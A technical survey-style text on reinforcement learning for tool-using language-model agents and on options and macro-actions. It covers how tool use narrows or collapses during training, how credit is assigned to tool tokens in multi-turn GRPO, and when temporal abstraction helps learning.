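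Rewarding tool use directly made the model zoom in more often but added little variety. Only correct answers that used the tool earned the extra reward, so they always scored higher than correct answers without it, and the model ended up using the tool every time. Midway through training, it zoomed in about three times as often as with the ordinary reward, but its crops for the same question overlapped about as much (0.557 against 0.554, where 1 means identical crops). With the entropy bonus, the overlap was 0.494, and the text before each crop also stayed more varied.

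A fixed entropy bonus was hard to tune because it either did almost nothing or led to mixed languages and repetitive loops. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by applying the bonus only when entropy fell below a target. The model still reached 62.5%, keeping nearly all of the gain, when they used this adaptive bonus for only the first 60 of about 100 training steps. Variety therefore mattered mainly early in training, before the model's behavior had settled into a pattern.

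The pattern appeared in two other settings. On a larger set of 6,000 spatial questions, tool use fell from about 40% to almost zero with the ordinary reward. In a medical task with several tools, including object detection and text recognition, accuracy was 46.3% with the ordinary reward, 47.2% with the extra reward for tool use and 48.8% with the entropy bonus. These differences are small, but the three methods rank in the same order as in the main experiment.

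Reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce tool use. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), a model trained on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, went from less than one tool call per attempt to about one, and its accuracy rose. A reliable arithmetic tool gives a clear advantage to attempts that use it. Zooming in on a photograph is often unnecessary for judging where objects are, so its advantage is small and uncertain.

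### Narrowing when there are many tools

An agent with many tools can keep using tools but settle on only a few of them. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to split problems into parts and hand them to tools, some of which are larger language models. The reward included a diversity term, half of it for making several calls at once and half for using at least three different tools. Without this term, training led to what they call path collapse, in which the number of different tools per attempt fell quickly and stayed low, and accuracy levelled off early at a lower value.

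The model would be expected to use fewer tools without the reward for using several, but its lower accuracy suggests that it had settled on a few too soon. That reward also covered simultaneous calls, which let the model check one answer against another, so variety may not account for the whole gain in accuracy. With the full reward, the model divided its calls almost equally among three language models (34%, 33% and 33%), whereas before training it sent most calls to one of them. The equal split doesn't show that it learned which language model suits which problem.

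Yuan and colleagues saw a decline like the one in the zooming agent when they skipped the initial training on example solutions. The untrained model rarely wrote valid tool calls, so most attempts that used tools failed. Reinforcement learning then pushed it towards answering directly in a single turn. The model gave up on tools before it could use them properly, even though the early failures showed only that its calls were badly formed.

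*TimeClaw* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in an agent that forecasts share prices and weather. The agent tries several approaches to practice problems, compares their errors and stores written lessons for later use. During practice, it tended to keep choosing familiar tools that had worked early on, which left it with few real alternatives to compare. The softmax formula can't explain this case, because the language model's weights never change and there is no gradient. In both cases, the agent's early choices determine what evidence it collects.

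Liu and colleagues' remedy, tool dropout, randomly hides frequently used tools during practice. A tool the agent has used n times stays visible with probability ((1 + n_min)/(1 + n))^α, where n_min is the count for the least-used tool and α sets the strength of the effect. With α = 1, a tool used 19 times stays visible 25% of the time if the least-used tool has been used four times. Tools essential to the task always stay visible. On four tasks, dropout made the agent try more of its tools early on and rely less on its five most-used tools. They don't report how dropout alone affects forecasting accuracy, so their results show broader practice but not better forecasts.

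Researchers also use "collapse" when training itself breaks down. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses* (2026), training made the tokens that structure tool calls far too likely, which disrupted the calls. This failure stops or reverses progress, whereas an agent that narrows its choices can keep improving, as the zooming agent did.

### Telling specialisation from premature narrowing

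A fall in tool use or entropy doesn't by itself show that anything has gone wrong. Specialisation is premature if the abandoned actions would have improved the final policy given more trials, and justified otherwise.

One way to test whether a trained agent gave up an action too soon is to make it take that action on a random half of the problems and see whether it does better on that half. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) examined 370 problems that a vision model failed without its cropping tool, both before and after training, and still failed when the tool was available. In 271 of them, the trained model never called the tool. Forcing a call on those problems would show how many the tool could have solved.

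If forcing the action doesn't help, the narrowing may still have been premature, because the agent may never have learned to use the action well. For example, making an agent dig once in the grid world would only waste a step. A better test is to restart training from an early checkpoint with more exploration, for instance by keeping the action's probability above 10% for a while. The extra exploration should then stop, so that the agent can drop the action if it is useless. If the final return is higher than in the original run, that run narrowed too soon.

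The run in which Kim and colleagues used the entropy bonus for only 60 steps comes close to this test. Accuracy was 3.3 points higher than with the ordinary reward, so ordinary training had narrowed the model's behavior too early. More likely, the model had settled on a few ways of reasoning and a few parts of each image. The decision to stop zooming was probably not the problem, because the full entropy run also ended with very little tool use and had the best accuracy.

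The training record can also show whether the agent had enough evidence when it dropped an action. Suppose attempts with a tool succeed 65% of the time and attempts without it 60%. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 1,500 attempts of each kind. If the agent had tried the tool only 100 times when its use began to fall, the decline reflected chance or the difficulty of learning to use the tool more than the tool's value. Another check is to train several agents with different random seeds. If they settle on different actions and earn different returns, at least some of them committed too early. Agreement on one action may mean the choice is right, but a flaw common to all the runs, such as badly formed tool calls at the start, would produce the same result.

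## Credit assignment in episodes with tool calls

An agent can misjudge how useful a tool is even after trying it hundreds of times, because a single reward at the end of the episode applies to every choice the agent made. If the agent searches well and then misreads the result, training penalizes the search as well as the misreading.

An episode can involve a very large number of choices. Zhang (2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment in *From Reasoning to Agentic* and reports that a school-level maths problem typically takes a language model one turn (one continuous output) and 200 to 800 tokens. Fixing a bug in a real software project typically takes 20 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens. In both cases, the only reward usually comes at the end, for success or failure.

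Tools also make each choice harder to judge. A line of algebra is right or wrong as soon as the model writes it, but the value of a search query depends on what the search returns. A call may time out or give a different result the second time, so researchers can't always rerun an episode from the middle to see whether another choice would have worked better. A call that found nothing may still have been the best choice given what the agent knew. Zhang warns that no general rule links episode length to noise in learning, which also depends on the baseline and on how much the episodes vary.

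### The same credit for every token

Many tool-using models train with multi-turn GRPO. Each attempt at a prompt is an episode of several turns, and each turn ends in a tool call or a final answer. As in ordinary GRPO, every token the model writes in an episode gets the same advantage. (In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026), the abbreviation MT-GRPO refers to a different method, which gives each turn its own credit.)

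Pointless calls in successful episodes therefore get positive credit. *TACO* (2026) also points out the reverse error, where sound reasoning gets negative credit if a later call makes the answer wrong.

Useful steps often receive negative credit in this way. *TAPO* (Dong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that search for text and images, with eight attempts at each question. More than half of the failed episodes contained a call that resembled one in a successful episode on the same question. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the first search in each failed episode. After 140 training steps, about 60% of these searches retrieved the same documents as a correct episode, yet all of them received negative credit.

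With enough data, many of these errors would cancel out. A useful search appears more often in successful episodes than in failed ones, so it should get positive credit on average. But training adds up credit over episodes of different lengths, which can bias the total credit for tool calls upward or downward.

### When the total turns negative

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) works out when the credit on all the tokens that form tool calls ("tool tokens") adds up to less than zero. In the version of multi-turn GRPO it analyses, each episode's reward counts once per turn in the group's mean and standard deviation. The advantages, added up over all turns, therefore come to zero. If every turn contained the same number of tool tokens, the positive and negative credit on them would cancel exactly. In general:

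total credit on tool tokens = M·σ·(d⁺ − d⁻)

Here M is the number of turns in the group, σ is the standard deviation of reward across those turns, and d⁺ and d⁻ are the average numbers of tool tokens per turn in correct and incorrect episodes. M and σ are positive, so the total is negative exactly when incorrect episodes contain more tool tokens per turn, on average, than correct ones. The formula assumes rewards of 0 or 1, at least one success and one failure in the group, and a model that has not changed since it produced the episodes.

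Suppose three of four episodes are correct, each with two turns and 40 tool tokens, and the incorrect episode has four turns and 160 tool tokens. Six of the ten turns belong to correct episodes, so the mean reward per turn is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49.

| Episodes | Turns | Tool tokens | Advantage of each token | Credit on tool tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct | 6 | 120 | +0.82 | +98 |
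| One incorrect | 4 | 160 | −1.22 | −196 |

The total is about −98, although three of the four episodes succeeded. It would be zero if the incorrect episode had only 80 tool tokens, because correct and incorrect episodes would then both average 20 tool tokens per turn. Counting each reward once per episode, as ordinary GRPO does, would lower the total here to about −208.

Even when the total is negative, the calls in the correct episodes get positive credit, and if the failed episode contained bad code, training should discourage it. If all four episodes begin with a tool call, the marker that opens this first call gets 3 × 0.82 − 1.22 = +1.22 in total. The same update can therefore encourage the model to call the tool while discouraging, on balance, what it writes in its calls.

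### Length weighting and retries

The total also depends on how training averages over episodes. One method averages over all tokens in a batch, which gives long episodes more weight. Another averages within each episode first, so every episode counts equally.

In the example, suppose each correct episode has 200 tokens in total and the incorrect one has 1,000. Averaging over tokens leaves the advantages unchanged but gives the incorrect episode 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%, and the average tool credit is −0.06. If every episode has equal weight, the average is +0.07, because tool tokens make up 20% of each correct episode but only 16% of the incorrect one.

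*When Credit Turns Against Tools* makes this comparison for 500 training batches from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model that was learning to solve maths problems with Python. The tool credit was negative in 8.2% of the batches with equal weights and in 80.8% with token weights, which the training run used. Switching from equal to token weights changed the credit from positive to negative in 368 batches (73.6%) and from negative to positive in five. Because this calculation reweights batches from a single run, it doesn't show how the model would have learned with equal weights.

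Incorrect episodes grow long partly because the model retries after a failed call. By the end of the run, the model made another call in the next turn 89% of the time when its first call failed, compared with 12% when it succeeded. The median amount of text after the first call was 2,048 tokens following a failure and 107 following a success.

Retrying a failed call is usually sensible, but the retry can be penalized even when it works. If a model writes code with a typo, fixes it, gets the right number and then misreads it, the fix receives the same negative advantage as the typo. All four models in the analysis retried more often in incorrect episodes than in correct ones (31% against 12% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 89% against 51% for Llama-3.2-1B). Part of this difference is probably because harder problems lead to both more failed calls and more wrong answers.

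### A training run that got worse

In the same 500-step run, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 39% at step 200 and then fell to 27%. A reference model without tools reached 35%, so access to Python went from helping to hurting accuracy during the run.

| Average over training steps | 1–200 | 201–500 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that used Python | 67.8% | 72.1% |
| Calls that ran successfully | 69.4% | 48.4% |
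| Calls per correct episode | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Calls per incorrect episode | 1.13 | 2.03 |
| Tool tokens per turn, correct minus incorrect | −24 | −122 |

The model kept calling Python about as often as before, but its code failed more often. The zooming agent's tool use, by contrast, collapsed to almost nothing. The maths prompts in *When Credit Turns Against Tools* instruct the model to run code at least once before answering, which may have kept the call rate up. The positive credit on the first call's opening marker could also have helped.

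These figures are consistent with negative credit damaging the model's tool calls, but worse tool calls could also have caused the negative credit. If the model's code got worse for some other reason, the model would retry more, its incorrect episodes would grow longer, and the tool credit would fall. The credit gap was also negative during the first 200 steps, when accuracy was improving. To separate cause from effect, researchers have to change the credit and see whether the decline stops.

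### Correcting the credit

Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), the remedy proposed in *When Credit Turns Against Tools*, adds three corrections to multi-turn GRPO.

Advantage Projection calculates the average advantage of all the tool tokens in a group. If the average is negative, it adds the same amount to each token's advantage to bring the average up to zero. In the example, the average is −98/280 = −0.35, so the advantage of tool tokens rises from 0.82 to 1.17 in the correct episodes and from −1.22 to −0.87 in the incorrect one, and the difference between them stays the same.

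Decision Contrast compares the average reward of episodes that used a tool with that of episodes that answered directly. It adds a multiple of the difference to the credit for tokens that open a tool call and subtracts the same amount from the credit for tokens that open a direct answer. It shrinks this correction when either group has few episodes. For example, if three of four attempts succeed with the tool and one of four succeeds without it, the difference is 0.5, and a typical shrinkage formula might reduce it to 0.25.

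Supervised Replay stores tool calls from correct episodes and trains the model to reproduce them in their original context. It therefore keeps reinforcing working calls even when the current batch contains few of them.

| Model and task | Multi-turn GRPO | TACA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, six maths benchmarks | 28.6% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, same benchmarks | 39.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, same benchmarks | 42.6% | 46.0% |
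| Llama-3.2-1B, same benchmarks | 13.6% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, programming (unit-test score) | 42.0 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, WebShop (simulated online shopping) | 56.8% | 67.2% |

Removing one correction lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on the maths benchmarks by 3.0 points for Advantage Projection, 2.7 for Decision Contrast and 3.0 for Supervised Replay. These losses add up to 8.7 points, almost twice the total gain of 4.6, so the corrections depend on one another. The result also only partly supports the theory of negative credit, because replay would help a model that was forgetting how to write valid calls, whatever the cause. On WebShop, GiGPO, a method that compares actions taken in the same state, reached 65.0%, so most of the gain there doesn't require TACA.

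Comparing against models trained without tools is a more direct test of whether the extra action hurts. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 39.9% on the maths benchmarks when trained with Python and multi-turn GRPO, compared with 36.4% when trained with ordinary GRPO and no tools. But it scored lower with Python on the easier benchmarks.

| Qwen2.5-3B | No tools, GRPO | Python, multi-turn GRPO | Python, TACA |
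|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school-level problems) | 81.9% | 79.6% | 83.4% |
| MATH500 (competition problems of mixed difficulty) | 62.5% | 58.9% | 64.5% |
| AIME 2024 (hard competition problems) | 5.6% | 13.6% | 15.6% |

With the standard training method, access to Python made the model worse at problems it could often solve without help and better at hard ones. TACA turned the losses into small gains, so the training method caused them, not the presence of the tool.

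Dong and colleagues cancel part of the negative credit on calls in failed episodes that resemble calls in successful ones, but never make that credit positive. Average accuracy on seven search benchmarks rose from 62.5% to 65.2%. The method works only if similar calls have similar value, which is more plausible for a search query than for a piece of code whose usefulness depends on earlier steps.

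*Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) discards incorrect episodes in which every tool call failed. This keeps long series of failed retries from receiving negative credit, but it also removes a penalty for writing broken code.

If developers know the correct calls in advance, they can avoid much of the problem by rewarding each part of a call separately. *ToolSample* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two existing methods on a test of tool calling. The method that gave separate rewards for the tool's name, the argument names and their values scored 57.0%, while the method that gave an all-or-nothing reward scored 53.9%. Open-ended tasks often have no list of correct calls to compare with.

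### When using a tool less is the right lesson

A model may also use a tool less because the tool really does make its answers worse. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, analyse an idealised learner in which the probability of each possible episode grows or shrinks in proportion to its advantage. If I is the share of episodes that use a tool, C their success rate and D the success rate of direct answers, then:

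rate of change of I = I·(1 − I)·(C − D)

Tool use rises if it leads to success more often than answering directly does, and falls otherwise. The number of tool tokens doesn't affect this, because this learner adjusts the probability of whole episodes.

Hu and colleagues tested the idea on a 7-billion-parameter vision model that could zoom in on images and run code. They trained three copies of the model on example solutions: one on solutions with a single tool call, one on solutions with two or three, and one on solutions with at least four. They then trained all three with the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct answers and did not penalize needless calls. By the end, the copy trained on single calls used a tool in about 75% of episodes, the copy trained on two or three calls in 20%, and the copy trained on at least four in less than 10%.

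Before reinforcement learning, the copy trained on examples with many tool calls answered 43% of the test questions correctly with tools available and 64% without them, so it could improve its accuracy by no longer calling tools. For the copy trained on single calls, the two figures were almost equal. The examples with many calls contained much less reasoning before each call, and the copy trained on them had apparently learned to call tools often without learning when they would help.

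As with premature narrowing, the test is to compare results with and without the tool on the same problems. If the tool helps but the agent still uses it less over time, credit assignment is at fault. The worked example can't settle this because all four episodes might use the tool, leaving none without it for comparison.

### Over-amplified control tokens

*Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses* describes a more abrupt failure. Its experiments used two models, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, and 300 training tasks that required several calls to different tools. A model earned a reward only if it got the whole interaction right.

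At first, the smaller model kept its tool calls and ordinary replies separate. Then stray pieces of tool-call formatting began to appear in the replies. By the end, it mostly wrote the marker that opens a tool call followed immediately by the marker that ends its turn. These markers are the control tokens that reinforcement learning had made far too likely. The smaller model's score fell from 3.5% to 0, and the larger model's from 12.5% to 1.5%.

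The smaller model still had the underlying ability to use tools. On a different benchmark, it scored 24.8% when calls had to be in another format, close to the original model's 26.0%. On the same benchmark in the format used during its training, it scored 0, while the original scored 31.6%.

Alternating reinforcement learning with supervised training on correct solutions prevented the collapse. When the supervised phases used problems on which every attempt had failed, the two models reached 20.0% and 23.3%. But the smaller model scored only 8.8% with the alternating method on the benchmark with the other call format. Supervised training before reinforcement learning helped the smaller model, but the larger one still collapsed to 0, probably because its supervised examples lacked a formatting element that the later prompts included.

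The two explanations can both be true. The first involves too much negative credit summed over all the tokens in a tool call, while the control-token explanation involves only a few of those tokens, the tool markers, becoming too likely. As in the worked example, an opening marker can gain credit while the call as a whole loses it. The failures also differ. The maths model kept writing code that failed more and more often, whereas the smaller model in the control-token experiments ended up writing empty calls.

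Both accounts could therefore be right about different runs, or about different tokens in the same run. The remedies don't show which account is right, because both remedies include supervised training on correct calls, which would help in either case. A better test would be to record the credit and probability of opening markers, code and closing markers separately until a model collapses. If a marker became more likely despite negative total credit, something other than its own credit would have to be raising its probability, such as updates to other tokens that share the same network.

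Deng and colleagues offer a third explanation for collapse in search agents. Correct and incorrect episodes often begin with nearly the same search, so lowering the probability of the incorrect ones can also lower that of the correct ones. In their runs, the probability of correct responses fell while the reward was still rising, and training later collapsed. Response length and the share of valid searches stayed nearly constant before the collapse, so longer episodes and extra retries can't explain it. Penalizing these drops in probability during training prevented the collapse and raised average scores over ordinary GRPO by 45% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 37% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

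### What remains untested

The models trained with TACA have at most 7 billion parameters, and most of the experiments use Python as the only tool. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* lists variation between training seeds as a question for further work, so the smaller gains, such as the 1.6 points for Llama-3.2-1B, may be partly due to chance. Larger models that make fewer failed calls might retry less and show a smaller imbalance.

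None of these experiments varies the number of tools alone. That number doesn't appear in the sign condition either, so a new tool affects the total only through the episodes it produces. An unreliable tool that the model keeps retrying would lower the total by adding tool tokens to failed episodes. But a very good tool could also lower it, because solving problems with one short call would reduce the tool tokens in correct episodes.

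A direct test would compare versions of the same model trained on the same tasks with one Python tool, with several identical copies of that tool under different names, and with added tools that are irrelevant to the tasks. Each version would need several training seeds and a record of the credit assigned to each tool. Repeating the comparison with episodes weighted by token count and then weighted equally would show whether extra tools do more harm when long failed episodes count for more.

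## Options and macro-actions

Credit assignment would be easier if the agent made fewer choices per episode, which it can do if some of its actions each replace a sequence of simpler ones, as "run north" does in the grid world. Researchers in automated planning tried such actions in the 1980s and found that they could add more computation than they saved.

### The utility problem in planning

A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. *Macro-Operators* (1985) describes a program that finds useful sequences of basic actions and treats each sequence as a single action, or macro. The method is particularly useful for puzzles such as Rubik's Cube, where solving one part can undo another.

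However, every stored macro adds an action to consider at each step. Suppose a problem takes eight steps with four basic actions, which gives 4⁸ = 65,536 sequences to search. A macro that shortens the solution to six steps reduces this to 5⁶ = 15,625. Storing two more macros that don't help with this problem raises it to 7⁶ = 117,649, which is more than with no macros at all. Finkelstein and Markovitch, in *A Selective Macro-learning Algorithm and its Application to the NxN Sliding-Tile Puzzle*, warn that macros can severely slow a planner in this way. They argue that a planner has to be selective about which macros it stores and when it uses them.

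*Selectively Generalizing Plans for Problem-Solving* (Minton, 1985) describes a planner called MORRIS, which saved part of a plan only if that part came up often or helped to solve a difficult subproblem. A later system, PRODIGY, learned rules about which choices to prefer or reject. Checking whether a rule applies takes time, so *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1987) points out that a rule helps only if it saves more time in total than these checks take. Minton used the term "utility problem" for the loss of performance that comes from learning too much.

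PRODIGY estimated each rule's utility as the search effort it saved minus the effort of using it. According to Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Book Review*, it typically kept only about 20% of the rules it had learned. Those rules made it two to three times as fast, close to the effect of hand-written rules. Zito-Wolf also describes a credit-assignment problem in which useless rules could reduce the savings credited to good ones, so PRODIGY sometimes chose the wrong rules to keep.

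For a planner, the drawback of an extra macro is the added computing time. A reinforcement-learning agent also has to learn from experience what each added action does.

### What an option consists of

Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard definition of an option, which has three parts:

- The initiation set I is the set of states in which the option may start.
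- The sub-policy π gives the action to take in each state while the option is running.
- The stopping rule β(s) gives the probability that the option ends when the agent reaches state s.

In the grid world, the agent may start "run north" on any square below the top row. The option's sub-policy always moves north, and its stopping probability is 1 in the top row and 0 everywhere else. A macro-action such as "north four times" would carry out the same four moves wherever the agent was.

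Q-learning needs only a small change to handle options. If the agent starts option o in state s, and the option ends k steps later in state s′, the update is:

Q(s,o) ← Q(s,o) + α·[r₁ + γ·r₂ + … + γ^(k−1)·r_k + γ^k·max Q(s′,o′) − Q(s,o)]

The maximum covers every option and every single move available in s′.

An option can carry value back over several steps in one update. Suppose the agent reaches the goal by running north and then east, with α = 1. The first success gives "run east" its correct value of 0.9³ = 0.73, and the second gives "run north" its correct value of 0.9⁴ × 0.73 = 0.48. The value therefore reaches the start in two episodes, whereas an agent taking the same route in single moves needs eight.

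An option also gives the agent one more choice in every state where the option may start. Each of the two runs may start on 20 squares, so together they enlarge the agent's table from 96 entries to 136. The initiation set determines how many entries an option adds. If "run north" could start only in the bottom-left corner and "run east" only in the top-left corner, the table would grow by just two entries, and the agent could still take the same route.

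### Doorway options in a grid of four rooms

Jong and colleagues tested options on a grid of 104 squares, divided into four rooms connected by four doorways. The agent starts in the upper-left room, and the goal is near the lower-right corner. The agent can move in four directions, but one move in five goes sideways. Each of the four added options takes the agent to one of the doorways. The doorways look like useful targets because every route to the goal passes through at least two of them.

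Earlier researchers had found that agents learned faster after discovering options of this kind during training. Those agents usually learned the sub-policies through experience replay, storing past steps and applying the Q-learning update to them again. Jong and colleagues tested whether replay alone could explain the improvement. All their agents used ordinary Q-learning for 20 episodes. Some then used replay to create the four options, while others replayed their experience the same number of times without creating any. Both groups improved markedly, and by the same amount, over agents that continued with Q-learning alone.

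Giving the agent options from the start did serious harm, even though their sub-policies were already optimal and the agent kept all its ordinary moves. All the action values began at 0, so the agent acted at random until it first reached the goal. Each option took it to a doorway at least five steps from the goal. Because it chose at random among four moves and the available options, it had only about a 4% chance of making five single moves in a row from a doorway, and those moves also had to go in the right direction. The options therefore worked much like the "reset" button in the grid world.

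Jong and colleagues found two ways to avoid this. Agents that received the options only after 20 episodes improved quickly from then on, because they already knew which squares near the goal were valuable. Agents that had the options from the start, but could not begin one in the goal's room, learned faster than ordinary Q-learning throughout. That restriction requires knowing which room contains the goal.

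Better exploration removed both the harm and the benefit of options. When Jong and colleagues gave every action a high initial value, agents with and without options learned at the same rate, even when an agent had an extra option that led straight to the goal. The agent still had to try every inferior action often enough to learn that it was inferior, and having a good option didn't reduce that work.

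Options can reduce the problem if they replace single moves instead of adding to them. In another experiment, the agent could use only options when it was outside the goal's room and only single moves when it was inside. It learned about as fast as the agents with restricted options. Apart from its starting square, it had to make decisions only in the goal's room and at the doorways. When the agent could also use options inside the goal's room, the problem returned.

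Removing moves can make some old policies unavailable. If the goal were in the middle of another room, this agent could never reach it. An agent also can't know which rooms it can safely pass through until it has explored them, and by then it has done the work that the options were supposed to save. Options learned in one task are therefore more likely to help in later, similar tasks.

### When fewer decisions make up for more choices

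Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024), in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate when options and macros are worth having. They consider environments where every action has a fixed effect and only the goal gives a reward. For an agent that has already gathered enough experience, they estimate the difficulty of learning from it as:

learning difficulty = number of actions × average length of the shortest solution

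From the start of the grid world, the difficulty (the number of actions times the solution length) is 4 × 8 = 32 with single moves and 6 × 2 = 12 with the two runs added. If the agent instead had to stop on the middle square, adding the runs would raise the difficulty from 4 × 4 = 16 to 6 × 4 = 24. Going from four actions to six lowers the difficulty only if it makes solutions more than a third shorter.

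How much macros can shorten solutions depends on how often the same sequences recur. If many solutions contain "north, north, east", one macro can shorten them all. If the solutions look random, no small set of macros will shorten many of them. Li and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call incompressibility, written here as I. It runs from 0 to 1 in environments where no sequence of actions solves the problem from two different starting states. If macros increase the number of actions from A to A⁺ in such an environment, then:

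new difficulty / old difficulty ≥ I·(A⁺·log A)/(A·log A⁺)

Suppose macros raise the number of actions from four to eight, so the fraction multiplying I is 1.33. Macros can then reduce the difficulty by at most 20% if I = 0.6, and they increase it by at least 20% if I = 0.9. If macros raise the number of actions to 16 instead, the fraction is 2, and the difficulty increases by at least 20% even if I = 0.6. With four basic actions and I above about 0.94, adding any macro makes learning harder.

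Options can do better than macros because their sub-policies respond to the state. The option "run north" works from any row, while a macro would need a different number of steps for each row. The inequality for macros therefore doesn't limit options in general.

Li and colleagues analyze exploration separately, measuring it by the probability that random play reaches the goal. Their bound for exploration has no penalty for the number of actions, so they conclude that well-chosen skills help exploration more than they help learning from experience. The doorway options made random play less likely to reach the goal, but this doesn't contradict their conclusion, because the bound limits what the best skills could achieve. They also construct environments where every possible macro makes exploration harder. In these environments, random sequences of basic actions already reach the goal from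 each starting state about as often as that state's importance warrants.

Experiments on four small problems tested the theory, using a method called LOVE to discover options. The last column shows the amount of experience the agent needed when it had options, divided by the amount it needed without them.

| Problem | Incompressibility | Experience needed |
|---|---|---|
| CliffWalking (grid world) | 0.00 | 0.000007 |
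| CompILE2 (grid world) | 0.15 | 0.00023 |
| 8-puzzle (sliding tiles) | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube | 0.81 | 0.73 |

The savings shrink as incompressibility rises, as the theory predicts, although the difference between the last two problems is well within the margin of error. The table can't show how often options do harm, because Li and colleagues recorded a ratio of 1 whenever options failed to help.

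The small saving on Rubik's Cube is consistent with how well macros worked for it in planning. A macro can help a planner by making the puzzle solvable at all, even if the resulting solution is long, but the learning difficulty depends on the length of the shortest solution.

### How long an option should last

*Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options* (Fruit and Lazaric, 2017) separates the effect of an option's length from the effect of having more choices. On a d-by-d grid, Fruit and Lazaric replaced the four single moves with four options, so the number of choices stayed the same. Each option moves the agent in one direction and is equally likely to stop after any number of steps from 1 to m, unless it reaches a wall first.

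Longer options mean that the agent makes fewer decisions, but they also make it overshoot more often. For large grids, Fruit and Lazaric estimate the regret with options, relative to the regret with single moves, as:

(1 + 2m²/d)·√(2/(m + 1))

The first factor reflects the overshooting, and the second reflects the saving in decisions. On a grid 100 squares wide, the result is about 0.83 for m = 4 and 1.28 for m = 10, so options of up to four squares would reduce regret by about a sixth, while options of up to ten squares would increase it by more than a quarter. The best length is proportional to the square root of the grid's width.

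The formula compares two upper bounds on regret, and an agent's actual regret may not match them. In simulations, however, the measured regret followed the same pattern, falling at first as the options got longer, then rising until it was higher than with single moves.

The stopping rule also makes a large difference. If every option goes exactly m squares, the agent may be unable to move directly to an adjacent square, and sometimes it can't get there until it reaches the goal and restarts elsewhere. Fruit and Lazaric's condition for an improvement then fails for every m. If each option can stop early, the agent can sometimes move a single square, which avoids this problem.

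### Copied and useless options in larger tasks

The theory deals with small problems, but the dungeon-game experiments in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* show similar drawbacks in larger ones. A controller picks an option and decides how many steps to run it for. Each option learns its sub-policy from its own reward. In one task, the agent must fight a horde of zombies and retreat when it needs to heal, so it has one option for raising its score and another for restoring its health. In the other task, it must collect gold and then reach a staircase before time runs out, so it has one option for collecting gold and another for reaching the staircase.

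In these tasks, adding one duplicate of each of the two useful options did no harm, while adding unrelated options, such as one for collecting gold during the zombie fight, slowed learning for a time. Even adding four duplicates of each useful option, for a total of ten options, made no significant difference. The agent with ten useful options therefore learned faster than the agent with two useful and two useless ones, so the usefulness of the options mattered more than their number. Each learning curve is an average of five training runs.

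The same experiments varied how many lengths the controller could choose from. Against the zombies, performance was best with eight lengths and fell with four, twelve or sixteen. In the gold task, only the version with four lengths did worse, and it just learned more slowly.

Agents with suitable options learned much better policies than agents without options. In the full game of NetHack, they were well ahead after 30 billion steps and still improving. The options helped only when they had their own rewards; an agent whose options learned only from the game score did no better than one without options. Adding the health reward to the ordinary agent's score didn't help either, probably because it discouraged fighting.

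The advantage comes from easier credit assignment. Healing in the zombie task takes dozens of steps and earns no reward until the agent can fight again. An ordinary agent has to learn that each of those steps is worthwhile, while the controller can make a single decision to heal. The controller's options also replace single moves entirely, as in the more successful experiments by Jong and colleagues.

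### Why more options seemed to help option-critic

Option-critic, a method from 2017, learns the sub-policies, the stopping rules and the choice among options from the task's reward, so it doesn't need a separate reward for each option. In its best-known demonstration, which also uses a grid of four rooms, agents with more options reached the goal faster, and the advantage was larger when the effects of moves were less predictable. Researchers took this as evidence that temporally extended actions help.

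Liu and Jing (2026) argue in *When Do Options Help?* that the demonstration doesn't show this, because adding options changes several things at once. It allows more kinds of extended behaviour, but it also gives the agent more separate sub-policies and makes more depend on how it chooses among them. They varied these factors separately, training agents for 1,000 episodes with 350 random seeds.

Liu and Jing also measured performance differently. The original demonstration used the number of steps per episode during training, which depends partly on how randomly the agent is acting at the time. Liu and Jing instead froze each trained agent, turned off exploration inside its options, and calculated the expected number of steps to the goal, averaged over all 103 starting squares with a limit of 1,000 steps. They could calculate this exactly because the grid is small and the effects of every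 move are known. The results therefore contain no error from running too few test episodes, although they still vary between training seeds.

In the task shown here, the agent loses 1 point for every step, so the best policy takes the shortest route. To test whether extended actions mattered, Liu and Jing made some agents choose an option again after every step, so no option lasted longer than one move. They also trained agents with the same restriction that took a random move 10% of the time during training.

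| Options | Steps to goal, learned stopping rule | Steps to goal, stop after every step | Steps to goal, stop after every step, with exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 | 45.2 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 | 55.1 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 | 85.0 |

Without exploration, increasing the number of options from one to eight improved performance about eightfold, whether or not the options could last longer than one step. Temporal extension therefore can't explain the improvement. With exploration, an agent with one option did better than an agent with eight options and no exploration, and adding options made performance steadily worse.

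The original settings make each sub-policy commit almost immediately to the first action that seems good, an extreme case of the lock-in that affects softmax policies. Liu and Jing call a sub-policy "necrotic" in a state if it has settled on an action that no optimal policy would take there. They could check this exactly, because the optimal actions are the ones that bring the agent closer to the goal.

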